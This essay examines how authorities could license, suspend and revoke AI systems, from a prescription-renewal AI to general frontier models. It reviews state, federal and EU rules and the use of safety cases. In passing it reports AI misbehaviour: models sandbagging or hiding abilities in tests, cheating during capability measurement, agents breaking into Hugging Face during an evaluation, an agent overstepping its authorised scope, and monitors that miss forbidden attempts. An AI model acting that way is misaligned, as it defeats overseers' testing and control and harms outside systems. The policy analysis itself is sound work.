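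An order also applies only within the authority's jurisdiction. California could not stop Waymo's freeway trips in Arizona, Florida or Texas, so riders there depended on the company's own decision. States that license the same renewal AI could agree to honour each other's emergency orders for a week while they examine the evidence. One state's mistaken order would then interrupt the service in all of those states, but only briefly.

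### When 1,000 clinics depend on one model

Removing one doctor in 1,000 costs patients 0.1 per cent of capacity, whereas revoking the licence of the one AI model that 1,000 clinics use takes away all the capacity it provides on the same day. If the company expects the regulator to hesitate because of this disruption, it may put less effort into preventing faults.

Waymo's freeway pause was an easier case because few riders would be stranded. They could still take its cars on surface streets or use another service, though Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) points out that losing freeways could change the routes, length and cost of its trips.

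A clinic could prepare for a suspension by keeping enough physicians to take over from the AI. Suppose each of the 1,000 clinics receives 100 renewal requests a month and a physician needs five minutes for each request. Each clinic would need just over eight hours of a physician's time a month, which most clinics with a physician could find for a few weeks. A clinic without one would need help from a telehealth service, and that service would need spare capacity for every such clinic at once. The authority could require a written fallback plan before it grants the licence, and a yearly drill in which the clinic works without the AI for a day.

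A second AI supplier would also help, provided its product uses a different underlying model. Two renewal services with different names could share a base model and fail together, so the licence register should record the model behind each one. An authority might also cap the share of a region's renewals that any one model handles. A cap would make a suspension less disruptive, but it could force some clinics to use a less accurate system, so fallback plans seem the better first step.

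### What evidence should justify an emergency order

An authority that waits for proof may leave a dangerous service running, and one that acts on every complaint will interrupt safe ones. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *H* the number of serious harms it would cause while the authority investigates, and *C* the number that patients would suffer because the service had stopped. A suspension prevents *pH* harms on average and causes *C*, so it is justified if

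*p* > *C*/*H*

Suppose the 1,000 clinics handle 100,000 renewals a month, the investigation takes a month, and the fault, if real, would seriously harm 20 patients in that time. Suppose also that one missed renewal in 10,000 leads to serious harm.

| Share of renewals that physicians can take over | Serious harms from a suspension | Probability of a fault needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | More than 50% |
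| 50% | 5 | More than 25% |
| 80% | 2 | More than 10% |

A fallback plan therefore lets the authority act on weaker evidence, and so does a narrower order. If the suspected fault involves blood-pressure drugs for pregnant patients, the authority could order the company to send only those requests to physicians, which would interrupt few renewals and prevent most of the harm.

Evidence of a fault can also be stronger for software than for a doctor. One bad decision by a doctor may be a slip, but inspectors can give the renewal AI the same record 100 times. If it approves a dangerous drug in most of those runs, every clinic that uses the same version and settings probably has the fault. One reproducible failure should be enough for the authority to issue an emergency order covering similar cases, without waiting for an injury. The DMV did not wait for one before it restricted Waymo.

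An unsupported complaint, perhaps from a competitor, should justify only a demand for logs. If the company refuses to provide them within a day or so, the authority cannot tell how far any fault extends, so a wider suspension becomes reasonable.

The company loses income before it has had a chance to respond, so the order should come with written reasons, the main evidence and an early hearing. It should also lapse after, say, 30 days unless the authority confirms it on fuller evidence. Secret test cases complicate the hearing, because showing them to the company would make them less useful for future tests. An independent examiner could review the secret cases while the company receives similar ones. Clinics should also be heard, since much of the harm from an interruption falls on them and their patients.

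### AI Deployment Authorisation

*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a digital certificate that would license one use of an AI system in one jurisdiction. It would cover the model, its data, the actions it may take, the human oversight and the shutdown mechanism. The system would receive scores from 0 to 100 for risk, alignment (how well it follows intended goals, professional norms and rules), effects on third parties, human control and auditability. By default, every score would have to reach a threshold, so high accuracy could not make up for an unreliable off switch. The authority could approve the use, approve it with conditions or deny it.

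The formula needs correcting before anyone can use it. Saparning defines risk as the probability and severity of harm but requires a minimum score for it, which, taken literally, would favour dangerous systems. The scales for risk and third-party effects presumably need to be reversed.

The authority could suspend or revoke a certificate on any of four grounds:

- A material incident occurs.
- The evidence behind the approval turns out to be inaccurate or incomplete.
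- The system changes beyond its approved scope.
- Regulators change the thresholds.

The second ground is useful against integrity lapses because it does not require proof that anyone meant to deceive. The third covers drift caused by updates, but not by a change in the patients when the system stays the same. The fourth can apply to a licence holder that has done nothing wrong, so an authority should normally allow time to adapt. None of the four covers a company that loses its insurance or its responsible official, so an authority would need to add a fifth.

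Revocations would go into a public log designed to reveal tampering. A pharmacy's computer could check the certificate before each prescription is filled, so a revocation could take effect within minutes. With such a log, riders and other states might also have learned about the Waymo order on 11 November instead of six days later. But the log can show only that nobody has altered a document since it was entered, not whether the document is true, so Saparning's claim that the system exposes fake audits seems too strong.

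The proposal would let insurers, regulators and infrastructure operators each end an authorisation. This would help when a regulator is reluctant to act, but it would also make wrongful revocations more likely. If each of the three had an independent 5 per cent chance a year of revoking a sound authorisation, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 14 per cent. A system would also lose its authorisation automatically if its scores fell below a threshold, so a faulty monitor could close 1,000 clinics overnight. It would be safer to let insurers and infrastructure operators demand an urgent review instead, and to limit automatic action to small steps such as sending more cases to physicians.

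### Returning under a new name

A company can easily evade the revocation of a certificate that covers only one exact use. The renewal company could change the model slightly, rename the product and apply again, or its owners could set up a new company. An authority could require every applicant to declare which models its model was built from, who owns and manages the company, and any earlier sanctions against those models or people. A false declaration would itself be a ground for revocation.

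A sanction for incompetence should apply to the faulty version and its unrepaired copies. It should not ban every descendant of a revoked model, because a corrected version is also a descendant. A new version should be eligible for a licence if it passes tests aimed at the old fault. A sanction for deception should follow the company and the managers responsible, but employees who had no part in the deception should be free to work elsewhere.

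### Models with public weights

A model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. If a supplier keeps them on its own computers and rents out access, an authority can order the supplier to switch the model off. If the developer has published them, anyone may already have a copy, and neither the developer nor the authority can recall those copies. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it.

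The authority can still control some uses. It could revoke the licence of any clinic that keeps running a banned renewal model, and require pharmacies to reject prescriptions from unlicensed services. This works for prescriptions because the patient needs a pharmacy to supply the drug, but not for medical advice, which a person can get from a model on a home computer without involving any licensed business.

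If a supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws an approved model, public weights also let clinics with their own copies keep using it while they look for a replacement. Outside researchers can examine the model for faults too. For a renewal service, where pharmacies can enforce a ban, these benefits may outweigh the authority's inability to shut down every copy. But if a model could cause serious harm without involving a pharmacy or any other licensed business, the authority's last chance to stop it is before the developer publishes the weights.

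## Can general-purpose frontier models be licensed in the same way?

A prescription-renewal AI has one task. Physicians can define good performance, and an examiner can test the system on a sample of the renewals a clinic receives. A frontier model has no fixed task. The same model may write software, explain a contract and operate a company's computers, and customers will find uses its developer never considered, so nobody has a complete list of tasks from which an examiner could draw a sample.

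People also fear general models partly for what they do well, because a model that knows enough could help someone make a biological weapon. A high score in chemistry might therefore be a reason to withhold a licence from a general model, though it would be a reason to license a renewal AI, which is dangerous if it knows too little about drugs.

The four classes of failure still apply, but they look different.

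| Failure | In a renewal AI | In a general-purpose frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Incompetence | Misses a drug that is dangerous for the patient | Cannot reliably refuse dangerous requests or keep to the permission a user gave it |
| Integrity lapse | The company leaves failed cases out of its results | The developer withholds evidence of a dangerous ability, or the model hides the ability during tests |
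| Unaccountable action | Clinic, vendor and model owner blame one another | Thousands of companies build on the model, or anyone can run a copy |
| Drift after approval | The supplier replaces the model | Someone gives the same model new tools or further training that make it more capable |

Dangerous skill fits this scheme awkwardly because the skill itself is not a failure. A model that understands viruses may help develop vaccines. The failure occurs when the safeguards around the skill do not work, so the table treats this failure as incompetence. An authority would have to measure both how much harm the model could do without its safeguards and how well those safeguards work.

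The developer's incentives are also reversed, because a company wants its renewal AI to do well in an examination but its frontier model to do badly in a test for dangerous abilities. A low score could mean that the model is harmless, that the testers did not try very hard or that the model deliberately underperformed. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability depended on how METR scored the model's cheating, which suggests that these possibilities are hard to tell apart.

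### The proposals of 2023

Sam Altman asked the US Senate in May 2023 for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, also told senators that the country needed a licensing regime, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a paper on how such approval might work.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework that would require developers to get a licence. Applicants would have to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and regulators could audit the applicants. These conditions concern a company's procedures, so they can apply to a model with no fixed task. But a company could maintain all four programmes and still release a dangerous model, unless regulators also decided which test results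 were unacceptable.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made the most detailed early argument that frontier models need special rules. It defines them as highly capable general models that could pose severe risks to public safety. It gives three reasons for the rules: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models can spread quickly through theft, copying or open release.

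Anderljung and colleagues would begin with safety standards and with reporting duties that let the government see what developers are doing. A supervisory authority could then punish developers that broke the standards. Licensing would go further by requiring proof of compliance beforehand, and they consider it justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches look inadequate. In 2023 they thought licensing existing models might be excessive.

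Frontier models could be licensed at two stages. A deployment licence would work roughly like drug approval. A company could not release a model widely until it had shown that the model met the standards. A development licence would apply earlier and might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. The United States already controls some dangerous research this way. Experimental aircraft need special certification before anyone may test them, and most people who hold certain dangerous biological agents must register and accept inspections.

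The argument for a development licence became stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A licence covering only public release would not have applied. Companies can also use a powerful model internally for months without releasing it. However, the authority would have to judge a training run before anyone knew what the resulting model could do, though it could still judge the developer's security and procedures.

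Anderljung and colleagues admit that their definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute. They suggest starting with models trained using more than some very large amount of computation, but note that better data and methods can achieve the same performance with less. Suppose the threshold is set at 10^26 operations because a dangerous ability takes that many to produce today, and the number needed halves every year. After four years, a developer could produce the same ability with a sixteenth of the computation, well below the threshold. The authority would have to either test for the ability directly or keep lowering the threshold, which would bring in more and more harmless models.

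### New York's licensing bill

New York bill A3356, the *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act*, shows how hard it is to write a broad licence into law. It would require a licence to operate any "high-risk" advanced AI system in the state, including systems that influence health care, guide vehicles, score credit or assist decisions by a government agency. A renewal AI would therefore need a licence, as would a frontier model used for any of these purposes. Most systems would not need a licence until they were used, but developers of autonomous weapons would need one before they started work.

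The bill would give New York's Secretary of State strong powers to withdraw licences. The Secretary could suspend a licence for up to 30 days without a hearing if there were a substantial risk of public harm, and could revoke one over any fact that would clearly have justified refusing it at the start. A developer could therefore lose its licence for leaving out a damaging test result, even without proof that it meant to deceive.

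Other provisions suit a prescription tool much better than a general model. Each operator would need a board of at least five people, which would report every year on all possible uses of the system, however unlikely, and assess the risks of each. A prescription-renewal company might manage this, but a frontier model has too many possible uses to list.

The bill's rules on changes to a licensed system are also weak. A licensee would need written consent before changing how the system makes decisions or adding functions, but consent would be automatic if the Secretary neither responded within 30 business days nor extended the deadline. "Updates" are exempt, and the bill defines them to include any change intended to improve performance. A developer could describe most retraining that way. The rules also refer to source code, but retraining changes a model's weights and may leave the code unchanged.

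The general civil penalty could not exceed the greater of the money gained from a violation and the damage it caused. If a company gained $10 million by hiding a fault that had not yet hurt anyone, it could be fined at most $10 million. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $2 million, so deterrence would have to come mostly from the threat of losing the licence.

### Objections to licensing developers

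Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, opposed Altman's plan in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). The FCC oversees more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Wheeler's experience, these licences protected their holders from competition and made them richer, and the holders used their political power to weaken the public duties attached to them.

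Wheeler also argued that freely available models would make a licence for the largest developers ineffective. He compared these models to pirate radio. The FCC once shut down a station run from a Brooklyn attic with an ordinary laptop and a transmitter, and a person with a downloaded model needs even less equipment. Wheeler would keep Altman's safety standards and the agency to enforce them, but apply the standards to everyone who offers AI. The standards would govern the effects of AI rather than how it is built, as building codes require a house to withstand an earthquake without telling the builder how to drive a nail.

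The comparison with the airwaves is weaker than it looks. Broadcasting licences have to exclude competitors because two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interference, but an authority can give a safety licence to every AI developer that qualifies, as it does with drivers. Wheeler's objection about free models is harder to answer. A licence can still be useful if only the most capable models have the dangerous ability, but its value will decline as free models catch up. Standards for effects come too late when the effect is an epidemic, so the worst risks would still require some check before release.

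*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether governments could carry out four common proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. Stanford HAI's summary, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, explains that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear standards for evaluating models, which would take months or years to establish. Licensing might also burden smaller developers most, impede useful safety research and leave a few wealthy companies with more of the market.

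They do not conclude that a government should choose one of the other three instead, because many of the same problems affect those too. An auditor also needs a standard to audit against, and a registration office needs a definition of who must register. Their argument is therefore partly a reason to build standards and expertise before deciding on a licence.

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated much of this. They warned that premature rules could become outdated and that regulators without enough expertise would depend on the companies they regulate. Their remedies include regularly revising the rules, requiring officials to wait before taking jobs in the industry, and subsidising smaller developers. Several contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which could all afford a licence, so their concern for small competitors deserves some scepticism. The remedies are still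 sensible, but they cost public money and would take time.

### What existing rules can block

Governments have adopted several measures for frontier AI since 2023, most of which rely on disclosure or voluntary cooperation.

California approved two laws on 9 September 2026. Senate Bill 813 creates independent verification organisations to assess AI systems, according to the opening text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The framework is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January, according to a press release from the office of the bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. California has thus begun to regulate auditors while letting developers choose whether to have their systems assessed. A June draft of SB 813 would have required procedures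 for suspending or ending an auditor's registration, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Those procedures could have been used to remove a bad auditor but not to take a model off the market.

New York's RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require them to get the state's approval for each model. The state can seek fines from developers that do not comply.

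The EU has the strongest powers to have a model withdrawn. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need permission to release a model. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine companies for misleading answers, so it can act against integrity lapses as well as dangerous models.

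The US government has rejected this approach for now. President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

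Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence. Congress could still create one, but agencies cannot use the order to do so. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* reports that the government had considered a 90-day review. It also suggests that developers may feel obliged to take part in the voluntary framework, because refusing could harm their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Such pressure might delay a release, but it gives developers no published standard to meet and no decision to appeal.

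In September, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. It relies largely on voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

| Measure | Can an authority block a model before release? | Can it restrict or withdraw a model later? |
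|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No, assessment is voluntary | No |
| California AB 1405 | No, it registers auditors | No |
| New York RAISE Act | No approval needed | No licence to withdraw, but the state can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | No approval needed | Yes, the Commission can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall and fine a developer that refuses |
| US executive order | No | No |
| White House accord | No | No |

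None of these measures is a licence in the full sense, because a developer can release a model without first proving anything to an authority. The EU's measure comes closest because it provides something like the power to revoke a licence, although developers don't need to obtain one first.

### Bills before the new Congress

US law may change soon. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Trump remains president. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for mandatory rules on frontier models, though divided government makes the content and timing of any law uncertain.

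The proposals differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. Licensing would require the developer to show that a model is safe enough before releasing it, while an injunction would block release only if the government showed that the model was too dangerous.

Anthropic's draft bill takes the second approach. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Department of Commerce could block a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. Registered outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk of this kind within 72 hours.

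A court protects well against an arbitrary ban, but the government might have only days to prove a danger using evidence that the developer mostly holds. California's DMV could restrict Waymo first and hold the hearing afterwards. Anthropic would be subject to its own bill, which is a reason to examine the high threshold closely.

Senate negotiators have discussed going further. A September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In the House, Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. The new version would override only weaker state laws and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The bill's Republican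 co-author has not yet agreed to the changes.

Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a licence modelled on national bank charters. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that an AI company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress to operate, and a smaller one the approval of a new federal authority. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, executives would certify compliance every quarter under penalty of perjury, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The proposal is still a framework, not a bill, and it does not define an "AI company". Requiring Congress to vote on each large developer seems unwise, because the decision could depend more on a company's political friends than on its safety record.

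### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report citing The Wall Street Journal.

A licensing authority would also care about this fault, which a test of skill alone would not catch. OpenAI evidently looked for it and acted on its findings, at some commercial cost. That is evidence that developers sometimes restrain themselves.

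But OpenAI set the test, ran it and judged the result. Outsiders do not know what rate of overstepping would have been acceptable, or whether OpenAI's earlier models would have passed. If a developer found a similar fault in another model and released the model anyway, the public might not find out. OpenAI could also reverse its decision on Astra without asking anyone in the United States, since no US authority had made it.

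To license a model, an authority would have to define "reliably" as a number before the test. Suppose an agent completes 3,000 randomly chosen tasks without overstepping. By the rule of three, its true rate of overstepping is probably below 1 in 1,000. If customers gave it 10 million similar tasks a day, it could still overstep up to 10,000 times daily. Most of those cases might be trivial, such as opening the wrong file, so the authority would also need separate limits for serious ones, such as entering another company's network.

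The limits would have to depend on which systems the model could access. The same rate of overstepping might be tolerable in an agent that edits documents on one computer but unacceptable in one that controls a bank's servers. An authority could therefore approve the model for conversation but forbid its use as an agent with access to outside systems. That would bring back something like a scope of practice, defined by the tools a model may use instead of by a profession's tasks. The authority could enforce this scope where the developer runs the model itself, but much less easily once the weights are public.

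### Safety cases instead of a fixed examination

In a fixed examination, every applicant answers the same questions. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has long required one from the operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, which differ too much for a single checklist to cover them all.

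The developer of an agent like Astra could build one in five steps:

1. It states the main claim, for example that releasing the agent to businesses will lead to fewer than one serious intrusion into outsiders' systems a year.
2. It lists the ways in which the claim could be false, such as the agent overstepping by itself, a criminal misusing it or a thief copying the weights.
3. It gives an argument and evidence against each, such as test results, attacks by outside experts and records of its security.
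4. It states the assumptions and the changes that would make the argument invalid, such as giving the agent a new tool.
5. The authority, or a reviewer it appoints, looks for gaps and accepts the case, rejects it or attaches conditions.

In a 2024 paper on safety cases for AI, Joshua Clymer and colleagues distinguished four kinds of argument a developer can make. The first three are that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, and that it would behave well even though it could cause one. The fourth, which a developer might use for AI much more powerful than today's, relies on the judgment of other AI systems that the developer has reason to trust. As models become more capable, the argument from inability will fail first, and the others are harder to prove.

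The weak point in a developer's risk estimate is often a hidden assumption. Suppose an agent attempts something forbidden in 1 task out of 1,000, and a monitoring program catches 99 per cent of attempts in tests. The developer might multiply the two and claim that an attempt gets past the monitor in only 1 task in 100,000. That is right if the monitor does as well in real use as in the tests. But if the agent's real attempts are mostly of a kind the monitor has trouble recognising, it might catch only half of them, and 1 task in 2,000 would involve an attempt that gets through. A reviewer who questions the assumption can find that the risk is 50 times what the developer claimed.

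This makes safety cases better suited than an examination to a general model. They can combine evidence about the model, its safeguards and the company, and they specify in advance which changes require a new review. But the applicant writes the argument, and a well-written one may hide that nobody looked for the real danger. A British Nimrod military aircraft had a safety case, but it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers.

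Reviewing such an argument takes more expertise than marking an examination, and it makes it easier for a friendly official to accept a weak argument. An authority could reduce that risk by also requiring a few fixed tests, which its own staff would run on versions of the model without safeguards. It could also pay a second team to argue that the case is wrong. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports already resemble the reviewer's part of this process, except that no authority has to approve the result.

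### Entrenchment and competition

The cost of a licence is largely fixed, so it falls hardest on small companies. If the tests, audits and legal work cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. Large developers could also help to write standards that match what they already do. Wheeler and Guha and colleagues have good reason to worry about this, especially as Altman, one of the first advocates of licensing, runs one of the companies that would benefit.

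A high threshold would exempt most small companies. The framework behind Anthropic's bill would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly spending on AI research exceeded $1 billion. This answers much of the objection, but a small company with a clever method could build a dangerous model without being covered. A threshold based on a model's tested abilities would close that gap, and the government could pay for the first round of tests so that start-ups would not have to spend millions to learn that they were exempt.

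Critics of voluntary commitments argue that competition will gradually weaken them. Suppose two developers are about to release similar models, and an extra month of testing would save each of them $100 million in lawsuits and lost trust. If only one waits, it loses $300 million in sales to the other.

| | Rival tests for a month | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for a month | No loss | Loses $300 million |
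| Developer releases at once | Gains $200 million | Loses $100 million |

The developer earns more by releasing at once, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and each loses $100 million, although each would have preferred that they both wait. A rule requiring both to test would leave them and the public better off. Anderljung and colleagues also expect self-regulation to be insufficient for frontier models.

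The result depends on who bears the harm. A developer that would lose $400 million from a failure would test even if its rival did not. This may partly explain why OpenAI held back Astra, since an agent that ignores its instructions is likely to hurt the customers who pay for it. A model that helps a stranger make a weapon mostly hurts people who have never dealt with the developer, so commercial caution protects them much less.

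Both sides could be right, because a licence can restrain a race among the largest developers and also keep new ones out. The risk of shutting out new developers is a good argument against licensing every general model or every company that uses one. It is a weaker argument against requiring approval for the few models that tests show could help cause mass casualties, because the public would gain little from having more suppliers of those. A national licence would not bind developers abroad, and licence holders would have a strong incentive to point this out whenever the authority wanted to refuse approval.
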